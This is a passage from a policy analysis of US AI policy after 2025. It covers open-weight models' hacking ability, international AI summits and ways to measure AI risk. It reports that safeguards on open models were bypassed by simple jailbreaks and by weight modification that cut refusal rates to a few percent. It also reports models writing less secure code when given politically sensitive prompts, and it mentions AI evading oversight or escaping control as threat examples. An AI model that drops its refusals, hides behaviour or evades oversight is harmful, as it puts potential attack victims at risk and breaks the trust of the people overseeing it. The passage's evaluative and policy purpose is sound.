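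A year later the Action Plan gave open models a geopolitical purpose. Open models could become global standards in business and research, it argued, so America needed leading ones "founded on American values". In the text that AGORA reproduces, the decision to release a model is "fundamentally up to the developer", and the government's task is to create a "supportive environment". The plan then recommended five actions:

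- develop a financial market for computing power, so that start-ups and academics can buy it without signing long contracts;
- work with technology companies to give researchers more computing power, models and data through the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a shared facility;
- prepare a lasting organisation to run that resource;
- publish a new national plan for AI research;
- have NTIA bring businesses and others together to encourage small and medium-sized companies to adopt open models.

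None of these actions required or paid companies to publish weights. The research resource's pilot had already begun in January 2024, under Biden. American developers could publish frontier models without federal permission both before and after the plan.

The government's attitude to future, more dangerous models was new. NTIA had treated freedom to publish as a policy that evidence could overturn. The Action Plan's passage on open models has no such condition, although the plan elsewhere recommended testing frontier systems for national security risks. This difference had no practical effect while open-weight models were fairly harmless, but it could have mattered by the summer of 2026, when some became good at hacking.

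### American releases and the reasons for them

OpenAI released two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019, on 5 August 2025, 13 days after the Action Plan. It had announced its intention to do so on 31 March, almost four months before the plan and ten weeks after DeepSeek published R1, so DeepSeek explains the timing better than the plan does. OpenAI said it wanted customers to be able to run and adapt models on their own machines. It also hoped that people around the world would build on American technology reflecting democratic values, which resembles the administration's reason for supporting open-weight models.

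In December 2025, Nvidia announced its Nemotron 3 family of models for other companies to build AI agents on. Nvidia has a commercial motive for this, because every company that runs its own model needs chips.

Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026. Amazon (2026) says customers wanted more control over their AI, either by running a model on their own hardware or by customising it with their own data. *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026) adds that they particularly wanted an open-weight model from an American provider. Federal warnings about Chinese models may have strengthened that preference. If so, those warnings did more to encourage the release than anything in the Action Plan.

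Meta seemed to become more cautious about open releases despite federal encouragement. Its Llama models had been the best-known American open-weight models during Biden's presidency. A week after the Action Plan appeared, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. Meta did not abandon open weights, and Amazon's comparison includes its Muse Spark Open model.

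### How far open models trail closed ones

Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading repository of open models in the year before November 2026, according to a congressional report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one company can download a model once and serve millions of customers with it, but Chinese models also did better than American ones in the latest independent ranking cited in the report, where the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

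Ergo has since narrowed the gap between the two countries. On DeepSWE, a public test of programming, Amazon reports 74.2% for Ergo and 77.9% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the latest model from China's Moonshot. Both beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at 71.2%. But both were far behind a closed model, Anthropic's Fable 5.2, on harder and less familiar tasks. On the longest of the test tasks that Amazon keeps out of its training data, Ergo scored 20.5, Kimi 13.1 and Fable 72.6. Amazon wrote this test and has a product to sell, but the result still counts against the claim that open models have caught up. Long tasks also matter most if the worry is an AI system acting on its own.

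Researchers often express the gap as a *lag*, the time between the release of a closed model and that of an open-weight model that performs about as well. The US testing centre's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) and the British study both used this method, and both found that GLM-5.2 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking at the time of testing. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared GLM-5.2's successor with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai.

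| Ability tested | Open-weight model | Similar closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability (CAISI) | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | About 6 months |
| Hacking benchmarks (CAISI) | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | About 4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| Attacks on simulated networks (AISI) | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
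| Building complete attacks on software flaws (Fasano and colleagues) | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 5 months |

Other estimates are similar or shorter. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* takes its four-month figure from Mozilla, which has long promoted open software. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched an earlier closed American model within 93 days, though it scored 11 to 12 points below the top closed models on a separate index.

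Open-weight models' lag behind closed models in hacking had shrunk from the 6 to 10 months that Britain's AISI measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI warned that its newer, shorter estimate did not predict how quickly open models would match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Z.ai's next model came close to Mythos at building attacks within five months, so the jump did not give defenders much extra time.

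General ability is not a reliable guide to hacking ability, so a government that relied only on general rankings in the summer of 2026 would have worried about the wrong Chinese model. Kimi K3 beat leading American models on several benchmarks that July, but it scored 32.2% in the joint American and British test of its hacking, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

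### How well the safeguards hold

The American centre gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack, and the model never refused. It was much less capable than the best closed models, scoring 21% on the full benchmark, compared with about 40% for the leading public American models and 57% for Mythos Preview. The British testers found that safeguards hardly hindered their work with open-weight models. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused, they asked again.

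The open model's lower price adds to the problem. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost the British institute an estimated $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make about two and a half times as many attempts with the open model, though defenders also benefit from the lower price.

Z.ai recognised the danger of its next model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that vetted security partners took part in the evaluation. No American rule required these steps, and they were more than some American companies had done for less capable models. But two weeks is much shorter than the months organisations can take to repair their software.

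Fasano and colleagues bypassed the strengthened controls between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. Bypassing them is even easier for someone who modifies the weights. According to the congressional report, modifying GLM-5.3's weights cut its refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%, at an estimated cost of $4,400.

GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage simulated attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was Irregular's best result for an open model. The simulated networks in the British tests also had no defenders responding to attacks, as real networks do, so the results do not mean that GLM-5.3 could bring down a power grid.

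The evidence on biology is thinner. The US centre found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive questions than American models did, but it measured only whether the model complied and how much detail it gave. It did not measure whether the answers were correct, so the result does not show how much a would-be attacker would gain.

Before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained a copy of the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, assuming that someone else would do the same. The copy did not reach the "High" threshold in OpenAI's framework, and it was only slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models. This is a sensible test for any developer to run before releasing weights, but it becomes harder to pass as models improve, unless rivals have already released an equally dangerous open-weight model.

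Some protections may survive publication better than refusals. In 2025, researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI and the British institute removed texts on dangerous biology from a model's training data. The model then resisted extensive attempts to teach it the missing knowledge, and it kept its unrelated abilities. It could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. The method seems less promising for hacking, because a model that is good at programming learns much of what hacking requires from ordinary code.

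Known misuse of open-weight models has mostly involved hacking. In their congressional report, the House Homeland Security Committee and China Select Committee (2026) describe attacks on several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within a few days in September and October 2026. Citing public reports, they write that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. The attacks were serious but far from a catastrophe. No biological attack has been publicly linked to an open-weight model.

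### The change of tone in 2026

Dean Ball, the Action Plan's lead writer, defended open-weight models in 2025. By July 2026 he was working for OpenAI, and *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) quotes him calling a world dominated by such models "a dystopian hellscape". Someone can want some open models and still fear a world with little else. But OpenAI sells access to closed models, and Moonshot was about to give away a competing product.

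Three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with advanced hacking skills. Members of Congress were more concerned about where the models came from. In September, Congress advanced a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

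The two House committees published their report on 20 November, after a seven-month investigation. In it, the Republican chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compare Chinese models to equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. The report's examples include Airbnb, whose assistant handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day using a version of an Alibaba model, and Anysphere, which built its main programming model on one from Moonshot.

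The comparison with Huawei is only partly right. A downloaded model can run on American servers without any connection to its developer, as Airbnb's does. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. DoorDash told the committees that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, though one that was part of a larger system might take up to six months. That is much easier than replacing equipment on thousands of radio towers. The report's argument about hidden behaviour is stronger, because it cites research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics.

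*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the chairs' main recommendations for Congress, which are to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, require better records of which models companies use, and build an American open-weight initiative. These measures might make American companies safer, but they would do almost nothing about a criminal who downloads GLM-5.3. The American initiative would also add to the supply of capable models that nobody can recall.

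### Whether promotion changed what people could download

The argument that the 2025 shift changed little is convincing for open-weight models. If Biden's policy of monitoring had continued after January 2025, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek would still have published their models, because US policy on open weights does not bind them. OpenAI had planned gpt-oss before the Action Plan, and Nvidia and Amazon had commercial reasons for their releases. Even if federal encouragement led to an extra American model or two, an attacker in late 2026 could have used a Chinese model instead with little loss. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Ergo on eight of the nine public benchmarks that Amazon reports, and in September the US testing centre found Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

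A stricter government might have used the option NTIA left open to restrict American releases once models became good at hacking. Attackers would have easily switched to Chinese models. American researchers and companies would have had to switch too, or pay for closed models.

The argument would change if an American company published the weights of a model like Fable 5.2 or Mythos, because that would make far more capability publicly available than any open-weight release so far. The Action Plan would leave the decision to the company, though after June 2026 officials would very likely try to stop the release. Despite federal encouragement, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have not given away their best models, which earn them too much money.

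Chinese open models also limit what Washington can achieve by controlling American releases. Anthropic held back Mythos, which gave selected defenders about five months to look for flaws before the Chinese open model GLM-5.3 was released. They found more than 10,000. After that, the software's safety depended on whether its owners had fixed them.

If Chinese companies stop giving their models away, American companies might determine how capable the best downloadable model is. A federal policy of leaving release decisions to developers would then carry much more risk than it did in 2025. The House report mentions that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, and some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate terms.

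## International cooperation after the Paris summit

American rules do not bind Chinese developers, and no country can recall a model once its weights are public. Limiting these dangers would take an agreement between governments, including those of the United States and China. Governments began discussing frontier AI together at Bletchley Park in 2023. Their experts kept working together after the Paris summit of February 2025, although many people who work on AI safety thought the summit had ended the effort. The effort lost a deadline and much of its political backing at Paris, but governments had not yet agreed on anything they would have had to enforce.

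### What Bletchley and Seoul had produced

Twenty-eight countries and the EU acknowledged in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They named cybersecurity, biotechnology and loss of control as particular worries, and resolved to study the risks together while each developed its own policies. The declaration contains no deadlines, inspections or penalties. A smaller group, which did not include China, also issued *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023), a statement on testing models with their developers.

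At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in France. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) also committed them, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below an intolerable level. But the commitments were voluntary, and each company set its own thresholds.

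The other promise came from ministers from 27 countries and the EU, who planned to identify the point at which a model's risks become severe. Their statement is included in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024). Their examples were a model that helps terrorists obtain chemical or biological weapons and one that evades human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. They had "the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. This was the closest governments had come to a common standard. China took part in the discussions but is not among the signatories listed in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

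The third product was a network of safety institutes. Nine countries and the European Commission launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). Its members are technical bodies that compare methods and share research. Torchio (2025), in *The Paris Summit*, points out that such institutes cannot strictly regulate anyone.

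| Text | Signatories | United States | China | Main undertaking on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Study the risks together |
| Bletchley statement on testing, November 2023 | 10 countries and the EU, with developers | Yes | No | Work together on testing models |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Support and connect safety institutes |
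| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Propose thresholds for severe risks |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | Yes | "Note" the earlier voluntary commitments |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 countries | Yes | Yes | Voluntary initiatives |

Only the Bletchley and New Delhi summits produced texts that both the United States and China signed, and neither text committed them to a specific limit on frontier models.

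### What happened in Paris

The signatories of the Paris statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada published in full, commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, called for AI that is safe and trustworthy, and promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity". They did not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control or the thresholds that ministers had planned to propose. Their concrete projects concerned public interest AI, energy use and the job market. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) treats the statement as non-binding, so the United States and Britain did not avoid any legal duty by refusing to sign.

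Canada's copy of the Paris summit statement lists 60 signatories, one fewer than CSIS counted. It includes 23 of the 29 participants at Bletchley. The six missing are the United States, Britain, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, though a country may be missing for reasons other than a refusal to sign.

Britain said it did not sign the declaration because the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with national security. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that Downing Street denied following the Trump administration and said it agreed with much of the statement. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to identify what the government disagreed with. A trade association welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with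 the United States. Both the stated concerns and the wish to stay close to the United States may have played a part, but Britain's later conduct fits the official explanation reasonably well, since it kept testing models for security risks and eventually sought an international agreement on them.

The American reasons for not signing are known mostly from press reports. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by RUSI, cites a Times report that the United States wanted no reference to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The final text mentions the UN and the environment but not existential risk. If the Times was right, the United States got its way on the only one of these points that concerned catastrophe and still refused to sign. It may not have needed to press hard for that omission, because the French organisers were dismissing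 existential risk as science fiction.

The organisers also left the Seoul commitments out of the programme, which Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, writing for RUSI, say excluded any follow-up from the companies that had promised frameworks. Ó hÉigeartaigh describes hastily arranged presentations in hotels around Paris. CSIS reports that the companies talked about new products on the main stage. Governments had set the companies a deadline but gave up the opportunity to ask publicly which of them had met it.

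The Seoul Declaration of May 2024 already calls the next meeting the "AI Action Summit", so France had chosen the new emphasis at least five months before Trump's election. The change of government in Washington explains the American refusal to sign the summit statement and Vice President Vance's speech much better than it explains the French agenda.

### Whether companies kept their Seoul promises

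Many companies published frameworks around the deadline. Six of the 16 original signatories had fully kept their commitments, four had partly kept them and six had fallen short, according to a civil society tracker cited in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Four more companies had signed since Seoul. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 published frameworks in March 2025.

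In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed the same 12 companies. Six signatories had published nothing that METR counted, including France's Mistral and all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI). IBM and Samsung had published documents covering only part of what they had promised. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts eight companies that had not honoured the commitment. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) credits Zhipu, now Z.ai, with a framework it was still putting into practice.

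The pattern suggests that the deadline mattered, since companies published when they expected interest at a summit, and METR added no new company in the following nine months. This evidence is only suggestive, because the companies still missing in March were probably the least willing and might not have published even if a minister had asked.

A published framework can also commit a company to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. The criteria are demanding for such a young industry, but the more serious finding is that the frameworks are often too vague to tell whether a company has kept its word. A proper follow-up session in Paris could have embarrassed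 Mistral but could not have enforced promises that nobody could check.

### The network of institutes

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said it would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The narrower remit still covered the dangers most relevant to catastrophe. By November 2026 the institute was briefing the prime minister on AI systems that might improve themselves without human direction.

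The international network also changed its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The United States, which chaired the network at the time of the Paris summit, remained a member.

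The members continued their technical work and had run three joint testing exercises by July 2025. The third tested AI agents and covered risks such as fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking. Such exercises are useful because a model's score depends on the details of the test, such as how many attempts the model gets and which tools it can use. A government that wants to rely on a foreign institute's result has to know that it would have tested the model in a similar way itself. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* describes another meeting in Seoul in July 2026. By then the members had produced their first document on best practice. The American and British institutes published their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in the same month.

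Expert cooperation among allies therefore survived the loss of American political support, with the same limits it had in 2024. The network cannot require a developer to hand over a model, and China is not a member. It also depends on governments allowing their companies to share unreleased models abroad. The secret American framework of 2026 might restrict such sharing.

### The scientific report, the United Nations and India

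Bletchley also led to a scientific assessment chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who worked with about a hundred other experts. They published the first full International AI Safety Report shortly before the Paris summit, where, Ó hÉigeartaigh writes, it was discussed in a back room. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) followed a year later, and Time magazine reported that the United States had declined to back it. The report summarises research and does not recommend policies, so losing an endorsement did not change what it could do, but it may well have reduced the attention American officials paid to it.

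The United States moved further away from the UN. In March 2024 it had sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which members adopted by consensus. In August 2025 the assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue between governments, two plans that the Paris signatories had reaffirmed. A month later Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies. The assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

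The panel can only inform governments. Chan and Alden, of the London School of Economics' foreign policy think tank, warn of a "hollowness risk" for new mechanisms of this kind. A panel without American backing seems especially exposed to this risk, because most of the companies it needs to understand are American.

India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The United States and China both endorsed its declaration, which shows that the Trump administration would still sign an international text on AI with few demands. The summits continue, with Switzerland due to host in 2027, but they have become broad meetings about the use of AI. Neither the Paris summit nor the New Delhi summit took up the thresholds from Seoul.

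### Talks between the United States and China

The US and Chinese governments held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. ITU lists this among the year's bilateral agreements. The agreement addressed a real danger but required little of either side, since neither wanted to give AI that control anyway. It had no way to check compliance and did not cover frontier models.

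Informal meetings between academics and former officials have covered the technical questions in more depth. ITU describes exercises in which American and Chinese participants work through a simulated crisis. These contacts can help prepare for formal diplomacy, but the participants cannot make commitments for their governments.

*Breaking the deadlock*, a March 2026 report from the British foreign policy institute Chatham House, finds that the United States and China still put national advantage ahead of cooperation. No public agreement under Biden or Trump has required either country to test or limit its frontier models. Keeping powerful models away from criminals and terrorists, which Ó hÉigeartaigh proposed after Paris, may be the most promising subject for cooperation, because both countries have a great deal of infrastructure to protect. Z.ai's two-week delay in releasing GLM-5.3 suggests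 that at least one Chinese developer sees the problem, but forbidding the release would be a much bigger step for the Chinese government.

### Britain's plan for the G20

In 2027 Britain will chair the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that Burnham, the prime minister, hoped to act as an "honest broker" for a global agreement. On 30 November he named the proposed agreement the Manchester Compact and said its central principle was that humans must always keep control of AI.

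The UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves good purposes such as medicine and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

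Burnham also offered other countries the AI Security Institute's expertise, and the institute was to publish proposed standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. This is much closer to the concerns of Bletchley than the Paris statement was. The second and third aims could become duties that governments enforce, though so far there are no proposed penalties or inspection rights.

The first aim faces a technical problem. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's own warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably show they will work on more powerful systems. A government could sign up to human control in good faith and still be unable to prove that a particular model met the standard. Compliance with duties to report incidents and admit outside experts would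 be easier to verify.

Politics may be harder still. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) stresses that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. Either could block a G20 text, because the group works by consensus, and the United States boycotted its 2025 summit in Johannesburg. Washington has since become more willing to control dangerous models, which should help, but it keeps its criteria secret, so other countries can hardly adopt them. Britain also weakens its own case by asking others to accept principles that it has not yet made binding on developers in Britain. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law.

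### Was an enforceable agreement within reach in 2025?

An enforceable agreement would have needed a shared definition of dangerous capabilities, tests good enough to detect them, a right for outsiders to check compliance, and a penalty for countries that cheated. In early 2025 governments had only promised to propose a definition, and China had not joined that promise. A formal treaty would also have needed the support of two-thirds of the US Senate, the same Senate Kamala Harris would have faced as president.

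The people most disappointed by Paris did not generally claim that such an agreement had been close. Before Bletchley, Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) said the summit would not deliver an international regulatory framework. Ó hÉigeartaigh describes the aims of the summits as better science, a place for companies to present their frameworks, and steps "towards" cooperation. Singer's *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (October 2024) described AI as one of the few openings for British cooperation with Beijing, which supports holding talks but doesn't imply that a treaty was likely.

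Campos and Touzet compare AI diplomacy with nuclear diplomacy, where a scientific conference in Geneva in 1955 helped rivals start talking. The precedent offers hope that enemies can cooperate, but progress was slow. Governments did not open the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature until 1968. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people and several dozen organisations called for an international agreement on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, governments have not made one.

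Torchio saw the first hopes of a global effort in Bletchley and Seoul, and a sharp break in Paris. This view has some merit. Within about a year, the earlier summits had produced a scientific report, a network and a deadline that prompted companies to act, and international standards often begin as voluntary ones. A government that wanted thresholds could have used Paris to ask for them.

But the evidence better fits the view that the consensus had never been tested. Signing the Bletchley Declaration required almost nothing of a government. When the Seoul texts became somewhat more specific, China did not sign them, and France was already planning a different kind of summit. The 2026 Chatham House analysis attributes the deadlock to the political economy of AI rather than a lack of foresight, and concludes that governments should prepare to act after an AI crisis because they are unlikely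 to do enough before one. On that view, a different American president would have kept the talks more cordial but would not have removed the reasons for the rivalry.

The shift to AI opportunity therefore probably did not prevent an enforceable agreement in 2025. It more likely set back preparation among allies by about two years, especially on risk thresholds. If ministers had agreed on even a rough definition of severe cyber risk by the time Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, other governments would have had a basis for deciding together which models to hold back and who should get them first. Britain now has to restart that work when models are more capable and the American government refuses to publish its own test.

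## Observations that could tell the readings apart

No AI catastrophe happened in the 22 months after Trump revoked the 2023 order, but this hardly helps to decide between the readings, because a catastrophe was unlikely in so short a time on any of them. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1% on the little-changed reading and 2% on the raised-risk reading. The chance of two years without one is then about 98% on the first and 96% on the second. Someone who began by thinking the two readings equally likely would now give the raised-risk reading a probability of 49.5%. At these rates, it would take about 108 years without a catastrophe to lower that to 25%.

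Smaller disasters are also too rare to tell the readings apart soon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median AI expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by the end of 2050. If such an event happened, the experts thought there was a one-in-four chance of it coming by 2031, which implies an overall chance of about 16% by then. An earlier answer has to come from more frequent events, such as safety tests, delays and near misses.

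### How much an observation should count

An observation helps only if it is more likely on one reading than on another. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the observation if the turn raised risk ÷ its probability if the turn changed little)

A finding that American companies shortened their safety tests might have a probability of 0.6 if the turn raised risk and 0.4 if it changed little. The ratio is 1.5, so someone who started at even odds should move to 1.5 to 1, raising their belief in the raised-risk reading from 50% to 60%. A second, independent sign with the same probabilities would multiply the odds by 1.5 again, to 2.25 to 1, or 69%. Even alarming news, such as models getting better at hacking, should not change the odds if it had the same probability under both readings, say 0.95, because the ratio would be 1.

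The signs may not be independent. A company under pressure from a rival might shorten its tests and weaken its safety framework in the same month, and the second sign would then add little to the first. The probabilities are also judgments. A sceptic who puts the first pair at 0.5 and 0.45 ends up at 53% instead of 60%. Writing the numbers down before looking at the data is safest, since people can make almost any event fit a favoured reading afterwards.

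A sign that would change many minds is of little use if it will probably never appear, so *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) ranks possible signs of AI danger by "value of information", which is how far people expect the answer to a question to move their beliefs. The researchers interviewed 24 experts and forecasters, drew 75 questions from the interviews, and asked eight skilled forecasters how each possible answer would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

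Of the questions compared, the most informative was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response. It scored 6.34% of the maximum possible value, while a popular question about restrictions on compute scored 0.13%. These scores come from only eight forecasters, who were thinking about extinction rather than the effect of a policy. Still, their answers suggest that a concrete harm and officials' response to it are stronger evidence about danger than a new rule.

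### Nine things to measure

The predictions below concern changes after January 2025 beyond the trends already under way.

| What to measure | If the turn raised risk | If it changed little | If it lowered risk | What could mislead | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days between finishing a model and releasing it | Fewer, mainly at American companies | Same trend as before | More, because a secure lead leaves time for tests | Automated tests are quicker; companies choose what "finished" means | Developers |
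| Share of frontier releases that outsiders test first | Falls | Steady | Steady or rising without a legal duty | A two-day test counts as much as a two-month one | Developers, METR, the American and British testing centres |
| Serious incidents, relative to how much people use AI | More | No break in the trend | Fewer | New reporting duties; narrow legal definitions | Cal OES, the EU AI Office, public databases |
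| Days between a warning and official action | More | No change | Fewer, with no outdated rules in the way | Hacking is easier to confirm than other dangers | The White House, the US testing centre, developers |
| Share of developers' staff and compute devoted to safety | Falls | Same trend as before | Rises | Companies decide which work to call safety | Developers |
| Experienced AI testers in government | Fewer | Steady | Steady, with better access to models | Agencies lend each other staff | The Commerce Department and other agencies |
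| Safeguards on the same model in different jurisdictions | Weaker where no law requires them | The same everywhere | As strong where no law requires them | Companies often sell one version worldwide | The EU AI Office, independent testers |
| Months by which Chinese models trail American ones | No clear prediction | Same trend as before | More | Distillation, smuggled chips, training aimed at benchmarks | Testing centres, Epoch AI |
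| Share of test orders for dangerous DNA that suppliers fill | Higher until late 2027 | About the same throughout | Lower once the new policy applies | Suppliers may recognise a test | Suppliers, NIST |

The best measures are mostly the hardest to get. For example, the time between finishing a model and releasing it is hard to measure because only developers know when they finished. A clear drop in that time for American models, but not for others, might have a probability of 0.7 on the raised-risk reading and 0.3 on the little-changed one. Seeing such a drop would then move someone from even odds to 70% on the raised-risk reading.

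The EU AI Office could work out a rough version from the notices it receives when a model is going to cross the compute threshold. The time from notice to release would include part of the training, but a company could not easily redefine it. The notices began in August 2025, so they don't cover the period before the shift.

Official response times have a similar gap, because the Biden administration never had to respond to a model like Mythos.

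### Incident records

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 AI incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A separate monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reached a monthly peak of 435 in January 2026.

The rise in yearly incidents is weak evidence that the shift raised risk. The yearly count had stayed below 100 until 2022, and it was climbing steeply well before Trump returned to office. More people were also using AI, which would have produced more incidents under any president. If a rise had a probability of 0.95 on the raised-risk reading and 0.9 on the little-changed one, someone who thought the two readings equally likely should raise the probability of the first only from 50% to about 51%.

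Most of the incidents also have nothing to do with catastrophe. The index's examples from 2025 include antisemitic posts by xAI's chatbot Grok, deepfake videos that scammers used to impersonate a Chinese actor, and fake websites posing as a bankrupt fabric shop.

The two databases also collect cases differently. Human editors check each entry in the AI Incident Database, which makes the records better but favours well-publicised cases in English. The OECD monitor gathers news automatically in many languages and sometimes logs things that are not incidents. In July 2026 it logged a petition by AI company employees about the dangers of rapid progress, under the title *AI Industry Employees Petition US Government to Slow AI Development* (2026). The automatic explanation was that the article discussed an AI system that had escaped control. A single escape can therefore enter the data again whenever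 someone calls for action in response to it.

A survey of businesses by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey found that 8% of organisations reported AI incidents in 2025, the same share as in 2024. But among the organisations that reported incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. Neither figure covers what happens inside frontier developers, where the most serious cases of 2026 began.

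Legal reporting duties should eventually produce better data, but at first they make trends harder to read. Suppose ten serious incidents happen every year. If the public learns of three in the first year and eight in the second because a new law requires reporting, the number of reported incidents nearly triples even though the danger hasn't increased. If the allegations in California's lawsuit against OpenAI are right, the gap between what companies know and what they publish can be that large.

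Narrow definitions, by contrast, lower incident counts. Under SB 53, as Davis Wright Tremaine describes it, the theft of a frontier model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a foreign intelligence service could copy the country's most dangerous model without adding to California's count if nobody was hurt.

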